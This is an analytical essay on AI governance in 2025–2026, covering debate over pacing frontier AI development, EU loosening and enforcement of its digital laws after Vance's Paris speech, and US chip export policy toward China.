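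Sacks, however, remained suspicious, and by 16 September he was calling the alarm a political ploy by major players and suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Sacks and his circle are hardly neutral observers of the industry either. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) calls the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "an unlikely marriage of convenience".

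### Can the labs slow themselves down?

If only one company slows down, its competitors overtake it, customers and researchers leave, and AI advances nearly as fast as before. Each company may therefore want everyone to slow down, yet keep racing itself. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed, described this pressure in July, among countries as well as companies. Anthropic made the same point about a pause by one lab, in a remark relayed in Downes's (2026) commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "It would change who the front-runner is".

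Sacks's reply has some force because Amodei was no longer alone in calling for a slower pace. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, had done the same, and together with Anthropic their companies did most of the frontier AI development in the United States. A company can also do a good deal by itself. Anthropic gave evaluators access, and OpenAI delayed a model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

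Sacks told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but in the same post he rejected the legal protection that such an agreement might need. Under antitrust law, each company can generally slow down for its own reasons, but courts view a pact between competitors to limit what they produce with great suspicion, even when the competitors have good intentions. Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

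Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. They argue that paying subscribers may get less for their money, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The allegations are unproven and the companies might win easily, but the lawsuit gives their lawyers a reason to advise against the sort of agreement Sacks recommended.

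Trump's allies were not alone in distrusting the waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they do want structured talks on AI safety. A private pact would let the leading companies decide among themselves how fast everyone moves, and they would be tempted to fix prices or divide up customers while they negotiated. A public law could impose the same limit on every developer without giving any of them that power. It would also remove the main reason for a company not to slow down alone.

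In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on "Pacing 2.0", writes that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Sacks can fairly cite these voluntary steps as proof that companies can act without being forced to. But they bind only Anthropic, which could reverse them if a competitor pulled ahead.

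Product liability, which Sacks preferred to an approval process, has a similar weakness. It encourages care by making a company pay after its product injures someone. This works for harms that a court can trace to the company and that the company can afford. The botnet Amodei described could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than many developers could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make them account for the full damage. Governments can also use both liability and advance testing. The EU already has safety duties for frontier models and is due to apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026.

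### Motive and merit

A self-interested request for regulation can still be right. An airline that has bought better safety equipment may want the law to require its competitors to buy it too, and passengers would be safer if it did. Amodei's motives are therefore a reason to examine his evidence and wording closely, but they don't show whether swarms of AI agents are dangerous. The argument that they are dangerous rests partly on the Hugging Face attack, which METR investigated and which embarrassed one of the companies now asking for restraint.

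Sceptics can point to Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Pacing might also protect the leading companies, depending on how a government wrote the limit. If every company could improve its models only at a fixed rate, the company in front would stay in front. If the law instead set a capability level that no company could pass without meeting a safety standard, companies further back could catch up while the leaders waited. In either case, small firms that build applications on other companies' models would have no new duties, though they would wait longer for better models.

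The choice of evaluator also matters. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot do. Vance's question about who benefits is useful here, because a company would benefit from an inspection that impressed the public but could not stop a release. The remedy would then be a stronger rule, under which the company did not choose its evaluators and a regulator could act on their findings.

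## How did European governments respond?

Vance's bluntest demand in Paris was that foreign governments stop "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He said that doing so was a terrible mistake for their own countries too. European leaders responded the same day by defending rules in general and promising to cut some of them. By the end of 2026, the EU had delayed much of the AI Act, which Vance never mentioned, and was still enforcing the Digital Services Act, which he had attacked.

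### The measures Vance had in view

Vance cited reports of new measures without saying which ones. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) says he particularly criticized the EU's approach to social media platforms and AI, so he may have meant any of several actions. The European Commission had been investigating Elon Musk's platform X under the Digital Services Act since December 2023, and in January 2025 it demanded internal documents about how X recommends posts. Adamson and Madhani note that Vance had already suggested rethinking American commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on X. The Commission was also close to decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that stops the largest platforms from using their position to shut out competitors.

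He may also have been thinking of a trade war. Trump was threatening Europe with tariffs, and *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure* (Birchard, 2025) points out that the EU could retaliate by restricting trade in services, which would hit American technology companies.

The Trump administration was more specific on 21 February, ten days after the speech, when Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to digital services taxes, fines and other burdens on American companies. The White House fact sheet named the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act as laws the administration would scrutinise, but not the AI Act.

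### The replies at the summit

Macron had made his concessions before Vance spoke. In his speech closing the summit's first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) said that Europeans were "most of the time too slow", and promised to simplify French and European rules and bring them into line with the rest of the world. His model was the rebuilding of Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, when the government set a deadline, streamlined procedures and put one person in charge. He wanted to treat data centres and approvals for AI products the same way. He also promised to keep protecting copyright and children. Macron had his own reasons to sound friendly to business, since the €109 billion of investment he celebrated was private money from French and foreign investors.

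Shortly after Vance's speech on Tuesday, Macron also stressed the need for regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit* (2025) quotes him calling global rules "the foundation, alongside innovation and acceleration" of what would allow AI to arrive and endure. Both reports describe this as an apparent rebuff to Vance.

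Like Chappaz in her foreword to Bengio's report, Macron emphasized trust, but he connected it with access. In remarks transcribed in *Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit* (Hendrix, 2025), he said people on every continent would need fair access to AI if they were to trust it, and that he did not want a world of powerful countries and their vassals. This answers Vance's offer of American leadership better than it answers his complaints about regulation. Macron defended international governance but, in the remarks quoted in these reports, did not address the Digital Services Act or the GDPR.

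Vance probably did not hear him. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration presses AI agenda at odds with Europe's*, Vance left the summit immediately after his own remarks, though he met Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, on the sidelines.

Von der Leyen also spoke after Vance. In her prepared text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she begins by calling the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety". Vance had just said he was not there to discuss AI safety. She said that AI needs people's confidence and has to be safe, and that "safety is in the interest of business". She also said that the AI Act exists to provide one set of safety rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national ones.

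Ursula von der Leyen argued against differing national rules, much as Draghi had. Her argument assumes that the member states would otherwise have written their own AI laws. She seemed to accept that a single law can also be a burden, since she then promised to cut red tape. Like Macron, she did not address the Digital Services Act or the GDPR.

Most of her speech was about investment. She announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion, which has two parts:

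- €150 billion that providers, investors and companies had pledged through the European AI Champions Initiative, a business group
- €50 billion that the EU would add, including, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres where European researchers and companies could train the biggest models

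Three-quarters of the headline figure was a private pledge, which von der Leyen welcomed but did not control. The gigafactories were the more definite commitment. She compared them to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva whose particle accelerator is too expensive for any one country. The Commission was already putting €10 billion into twelve smaller "AI factories", which give start-ups and scientists time on public supercomputers. She denied that Europe had lost the race to the United States and China, and said it should concentrate on using AI in industry.

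Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, came closest to defending the law Vance had criticised. Hendrix quotes her listing the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act as the main laws for a digital environment that is "fair and safe and democratic". She then said the Commission had to take seriously the many complaints about bureaucracy from European start-ups and industry.

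At a separate business event in Paris, two officials shared Vance's worry about dominant companies. French Tech Journal's *AI Summit For Action Day 2* reports that Bernhard Kluttig of the German economy ministry wanted fair competition so that "no single player dominates the field". Benoît Cœuré, head of France's competition authority, warned of monopolies. They thought regulators should deal with incumbents, while Vance suspected that incumbents used regulation to protect themselves. Still, hardly anyone in government was asking for new AI laws, and Oman Observer describes agreement across the Atlantic that 2025 was not the year for them.

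### Britain renames its institute

Britain had more freedom than France or Germany to align with Washington on AI, because it had left the EU and was not bound by the AI Act. After Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, the prime minister's spokesman, Tom Wells, denied that it was doing so, telling reporters: "This is not about the U.S." On 14 February, three days after Vance's Paris speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Vance spoke at the same conference that day and attacked European limits on speech.

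Ministers gave two reasons for the new name that are not fully consistent. The first was that it described what the institute already did. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His statement to the Commons refers to priorities the team had always had (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025), and Computer Weekly quotes him saying that the institute's work "won't change".

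The other reason was a change of emphasis. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said that protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime would become founding principles of Britain's approach. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain dropped, at least in name, the part of "safety" that Vance and his allies disliked most, but kept the part that worried Bengio.

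Kyle's own tone fell between the two. In his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", in language similar to Vance's, and then said that none of AI's benefits would be possible unless governments could mitigate its risks.

Britain's delay of a promised AI law is better evidence of a change in its policy than the renaming of its AI Safety Institute. In July 2024 the government said it would put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Press reports in February 2025 said ministers were delaying the bill, partly to stay close to the Trump administration, and they had not introduced it by the end of the year. Britain still came under American pressure. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology agreement that the two countries had signed in September, reportedly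 because of disputes that included Britain's digital services tax.

### What the EU loosened

On 11 February, while the summit was still going on, the European Commission adopted its 2025 work programme, which listed the AI Liability Directive among proposals to withdraw. This was the first European retreat after the speech, and it came so soon that it looked like a result of it.

The Commission had proposed that directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue for compensation. Claimants normally have to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. This is difficult when, for example, a company's AI system rejected a job application and nobody outside the company can see how. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a duty of care and this probably influenced the system's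 output, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused that output unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal and formally withdrew it in October 2025.

A larger change followed on 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The part on AI passed the European Parliament in June 2026, as European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval by national governments on 29 June. The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, changed the timetable as follows:

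| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but did not abolish them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that companies in all eight categories of high-risk use will still have to manage risks, check their data and provide for human oversight. Smaller organisations got simpler obligations. The omnibus made the law stricter in one place, by extending its restrictions to sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI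 Act implementation*, a summary by the public policy professor Philip Haynes.

Critics of the AI Act were disappointed. Raposo (2026), who thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels only gained time. She is right about the content of the duties, but delaying them by sixteen months saves companies money and makes it easier to postpone the law again. The Commission also proposed amending the GDPR, partly to clarify that developers may train AI on personal data. That proposal was closer to one of Vance's complaints.

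### What the EU went on enforcing

The Commission continued to fine American companies through 2025, and the administration objected each time.

| Date | Fine | American response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, under the DMA | The White House called the fines economic extortion |
| September 2025 | Google €2.95 billion, under competition law | Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs |
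| December 2025 | X €120 million, under the Digital Services Act | The administration threatened European service companies and barred five Europeans from the country |

The fine on X was the first under the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X misled users by selling the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. None of these findings required X to delete anyone's opinion, although Vance had written the day before the fine that the EU was about to punish the company "for not engaging in censorship". But the Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content and manipulation, and that part of the case does raise Vance's question of what adults may read.

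American pressure had been growing since the February memorandum. In May 2025 the State Department said it would refuse visas to foreign officials who, in its view, censored Americans. In August Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. After the fine on X, the US trade representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four people from organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Macron called this intimidation.

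The threats did not stop enforcement. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation of X because users had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. But the threats may have affected the timing. The Commission reportedly delayed its fine on Google by several days in September 2025, after its trade commissioner worried about the effect on a tariff agreement. The fine on X was also smaller than the other three.

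### Did the speech cause the loosening?

The EU had decided to simplify its rules before Vance came to Paris. Draghi published his report on competitiveness in September 2024. That November, EU leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution". On 29 January 2025 the Commission promised to cut the administrative burden on companies by at least a quarter, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. Macron made his promises on 10 February, the day before Vance spoke. In his speech, Vance said he liked to see a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the summit's conversations.

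The speech cannot explain the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive either. The withdrawal was part of the Commission's work programme, which was adopted on the same day as the speech but takes officials weeks to prepare. IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* notes that Politico had already reported that the programme would drop some long-debated digital proposals. Virkkunen told the *Financial Times* that week that the Commission aimed to make Europe more competitive and was not acting under American pressure. She would have had to deny such pressure in any case, but the timing supports her account.

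Broader American pressure is harder to rule out, because it had also begun before the speech. Trump had complained about European fines in January. Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit* reports that on the summit's first day Brian Chen of Data & Society, an American research organisation, was already worried that pressure from the United States and elsewhere would weaken the AI Act. Birchard reports that some in Brussels privately thought being kind to big technology companies might win favour with Washington.

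The omnibus is the best test of the speech's influence, because the Commission proposed it nine months later, after changing its mind. In July 2025 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, in a letter organised by the European AI Champions Initiative, whose €150 billion pledge von der Leyen had welcomed in Paris. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Before the Commission made its proposal in November, Draghi also asked for a delay, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were running late. In the same period, the EU concluded a trade agreement with Trump, and he made new threats against it.

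Judging by which rules it softened, the Commission was probably not acting mainly out of fear of Washington. European industry mainly wanted relief from the high-risk rules, which cover any bank, hospital or manufacturer that uses AI in certain ways, and it got a delay. The US government mainly wanted changes to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, but the omnibus left the core of both in place. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall largely on American developers, began on time, even though the US government had urged the Commission to drop the code of practice that explains how to meet them.

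European industry therefore looks like the stronger influence on the omnibus, with Washington adding urgency. The two influences are hard to separate, because American companies also lobbied against the AI Act and benefit from the delay. The comparison also covers only changes to the written law. Hendrix reports that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said on the day of the speech that the real fight would be over how the EU implemented and enforced its laws. In Birchard's article, Carla Hustedt of Germany's Mercator Foundation feared that the anti-regulation mood would stop Europeans from taking implementation seriously. When a regulator opens fewer cases or settles for smaller fines, it leaves little evidence of why. If the speech had any effect of its own, it is more likely to be in how the EU applies its laws than in the omnibus.

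### The demand for independence

Vance offered Europe a place in an American-led AI industry, but many European leaders wanted to depend less on American AI. The day before the speech, Macron urged large European companies to buy European technology, saying that Americans, Chinese and Indians prefer a good solution made at home. He said he had nothing against American or Asian products.

In November 2025 France and Germany co-hosted a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, one day before the Commission proposed the omnibus. Science|Business reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called there for "radical simplification" of European rules, and that Macron made simplification one of his three priorities for Europe at an AI conference in Paris the following week. France was by then promoting homegrown models as an alternative to American and Chinese ones. Vance had presented deregulation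 as a condition of partnership with the United States, but Merz and Macron wanted it partly so that Europe could do without that partnership if necessary.

The demand grew stronger in June 2026, when Washington restricted access to leading American models. European companies that built their products on American models now had to plan for a cut-off, which they could previously treat as a remote political risk. The restrictions also made Vance's promise that the United States would be the partner of choice less credible, because a supplier that can withdraw a product at short notice is risky, even if it has good security reasons for doing so.

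Europe's plans only partly solve this problem. Gigafactories would let European developers train large models in Europe, but mostly on chips designed by Nvidia, whose exports the American government can also restrict. In September 2025, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. ASML also gives Europe some leverage, since American chip designers depend on its machines too. Open source, which von der Leyen emphasized, offers another kind of protection. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the American government decides, though that model may be less capable than the ones the company has lost access to.

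## What did the warning about China mean, and did Washington keep to it?

China was the only other large supplier for countries that wanted to depend less on American AI, and in Paris Vance warned them against it. He also promised to keep American chips and AI capabilities away from adversaries, a promise the administration only partly kept. In December 2025 it agreed to let China buy far better chips than the one it had banned that April, and Beijing did more than Washington to keep deliveries small. Meanwhile, American companies were building Chinese models into their own products.

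### The lesson of cameras and 5G

Vance pointed to the precedent of the subsidised cameras and 5G equipment that many governments had already bought. In Roll Call's transcript, he says that he and some others in the room have learned from experience that the "authoritarian master" behind such deals "seeks to infiltrate, dig in and seize your information infrastructure". His description covers spying through the equipment, making it too expensive to remove, and gaining the power to control or shut down a network.

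The evidence for the warning is strongest for equipment that is hard to remove. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) say that the House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 about Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment. Small rural telephone companies kept buying from them because the equipment was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

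Evidence that Beijing spies through exported equipment is more circumstantial. In 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. Huawei had supplied some of the computer equipment, but nobody has publicly shown that it took part. In 2019 a British centre that inspects Huawei's products reported serious flaws in the company's software. Britain's cyber security agency did not believe the Chinese state had put them there, but spies could still exploit them.

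China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds to the worry. It requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a buyer has to consider what Beijing could later demand of a supplier. But avoiding Chinese suppliers closes only one route into a network. The Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whose break-ins at American telephone companies came to light in 2024, got in partly through equipment made by Cisco, an American company. As for seizing infrastructure, there is no public case of Beijing using exported 5G equipment to shut down another country's network.

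### China's reply

Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as President Xi Jinping's special representative. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, he said China was willing to work with other countries to develop AI, keep it secure and share its benefits. China then signed the Paris declaration, which Vance's government had refused to sign. The declaration is not binding, so China gave up little by signing it, but doing so made China look more cooperative than the United States. During the summit, Chinese institutions also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the Western safety institutes.

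Five days before the speech, after several governments had banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, the Chinese foreign ministry responded to the charge of spying. A spokesman said Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This is a weak assurance because Chinese law lets the state demand help from companies, so such a demand would be legal.

China again called for cooperation in July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan. At a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. Vance had warned those countries in Paris that accepting such offers would tie them to an authoritarian master.

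### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

Vance promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". The main pathway was advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train and run leading models. The United States had restricted their sale to China since October 2022.

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licences and controlled the export of some models' trained parameters. American companies and allied governments protested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The department formally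 rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, although people often call the May 2025 announcement a repeal. For the year and a half in between, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

Washington's policy on direct sales to China changed more sharply. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the earlier limits. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped sales. The administration reversed the decision in July. At the end of that month Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors, the same suspicion Vance had raised about Chinese cameras. Nvidia denied that it did. In August Washington agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue, while Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

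On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, describes the H200 as roughly six times more powerful than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, put this into effect on 13 January with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The bureau had until then presumed it would refuse such licences, but it would now judge each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips separately, provided the applicant met certain security requirements.

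### Approved, but mostly not delivered

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public how many chips the administration had approved for sale to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips there, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

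The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" and doubted that the department had seriously reviewed the risks. He described the chips as shipped, but the records show only that they were approved. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* lends some support to his doubt about the review. It cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

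Far fewer chips reached China. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that by mid-May 2026 about ten companies had licences but none had received a chip, because Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. Trump took Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Beijing to try to break the deadlock. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports". James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent received chips in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Reuters later learned that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. By November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

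The small number of deliveries is poor evidence that Washington kept Vance's promise, because Washington had opened the pathway and the Chinese government let little through.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. American rules covered this only in part before 19 November 2026, when a rule addressing the gap took effect. As Morrison Foerster explain, anyone exporting advanced AI chips to any country now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese.

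The rule measures computing power in "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and sets the threshold at 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule counts data centres that work together as one, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading customers across several sites. It also covers chips that an operator bought for other customers and later switches to Chinese customers. Operators whose data centres already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

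The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. The rule is closer to what Vance promised than anything the administration had done about chips since the H20 ban. But it depends on exporters and data centres finding out who really owns their customers, which shell companies can make difficult.

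The officials who tightened the rules were apparently not the ones who had loosened them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over foreign chip sales. Because the January policy on the H200 remained in place, a Chinese company could get permission to buy tens of thousands of H200s, while a data centre that wanted to rent 800 of them to that company needed its own licence.

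American AI capabilities also reached China by routes other than chips. The House Homeland Security and China committees cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American frontier models and train their own models on those answers. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of a model's abilities without anyone stealing its parameters. Distillation still requires chips, but fewer than a developer would need to reach the same level alone.

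### Should the United States sell?

The case for selling Nvidia's chips to China is mostly about dependence. Developers who write software for those chips have to rework it to use another company's, so each sale makes switching harder. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. If Nvidia doesn't sell there, Huawei gets the customers, along with the money and experience it needs to improve its own chips, and may later compete with Nvidia in other countries. Sales also help pay for American research.

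Opponents reply that computing power is what Chinese AI companies lack most. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem. Better chips would let such companies train stronger models and run more copies of them, including for the Chinese armed forces. These companies could also use American chips now and switch to Chinese ones as soon as those are good enough. Their dependence on American chips would then be temporary, and China would keep what it had built with them.

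The case for selling chips to China awkwardly resembles the Paris speech. Vance told foreign governments that a rival's technology would become entrenched until they could not remove it, and Lutnick hoped that American technology would do this to China. Beijing held its companies back, apparently drawing the conclusion Vance recommended, and James describes a Chinese market that domestic chipmakers had largely taken over by the time the H200s arrived. The sales have so far done little to make China dependent on American technology. They have not caused the surge in Chinese computing power that opponents feared either, because the deliveries were so small. Opponents would have much more reason to worry if Beijing changed its mind and companies used all their approvals.

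### Selling whole AI systems

Vance paired his warning with a promise that America would be the partner of choice. In July 2025, alongside the AI Action Plan, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete American AI systems. Groups of companies would assemble packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government would support the packages it selected with diplomacy and finance. A country that bought a full American package would have less reason to turn to Huawei or DeepSeek for any part of its AI system.

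The largest early results came from deals between governments, and the first of them preceded the programme. In May 2025 Trump announced a huge AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and that November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. G42 best fits the bargain Vance described, because it had agreed to phase out Chinese equipment in order to work with American companies, but it made that choice before he took office. The Gulf states are also unusual customers, with plenty of money and energy, so their purchases don't show that poorer countries would choose an American package over a cheap Chinese one.

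Washington has since become a less convenient supplier. Local companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, the kind of growing markets an export programme needs, now need a licence for American chips. Operators with headquarters in the United States generally don't, so these countries can still get American computing power, but mostly from American-owned data centres. The model restrictions of June 2026 had already given European companies reason to plan for a cut-off. They included a Commerce Department directive that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand warned that foreign customers "will plan around that uncertainty" by adopting Chinese or other systems instead (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

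### Did allies and American companies listen?

Some allies had acted on similar warnings before Vance's speech. Germany agreed with its telephone companies in 2024 to remove Huawei and ZTE from the core of its 5G networks by the end of 2026, and Free Malaysia Today noted on the day of the speech that a growing number of countries were blocking DeepSeek on government devices. Others didn't follow. In July 2025 it emerged that Spain had given Huawei contracts for the highly sensitive job of storing recordings of court-approved wiretaps. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring all EU countries to remove high-risk suppliers from their mobile networks, which suggests that voluntary advice had not been enough.

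American companies are the harder case for Vance, since his own government had authority over them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security and China committees reported on a seven-month investigation that used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as examples. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. According to Bot Mutiny's blog summary, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer.

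Price was the main reason. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies also like being able to download a model and adapt it to their own task instead of "paying top dollar" for a closed one. DoorDash planned to use an American provider for its most sensitive work and Chinese models for routine analysis. Bresnick was more worried about start-ups short of money, which might be less careful about putting sensitive data into foreign models.

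The committees' chairmen compared this with Huawei, much as Vance had compared AI with 5G. The comparison is better for some Chinese products than for others:

| Chinese product | Who runs it | Can the supplier reach the data? | What it takes to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G equipment | The telephone company, often with the supplier's help | Possibly, through maintenance and updates | Replacing hardware |
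| Chatbot app such as DeepSeek's | The Chinese company | Yes, it stores the data | Changing apps |
| Open-weight model on one's own servers | The user | Not through ordinary use | Retesting and rebuilding products |

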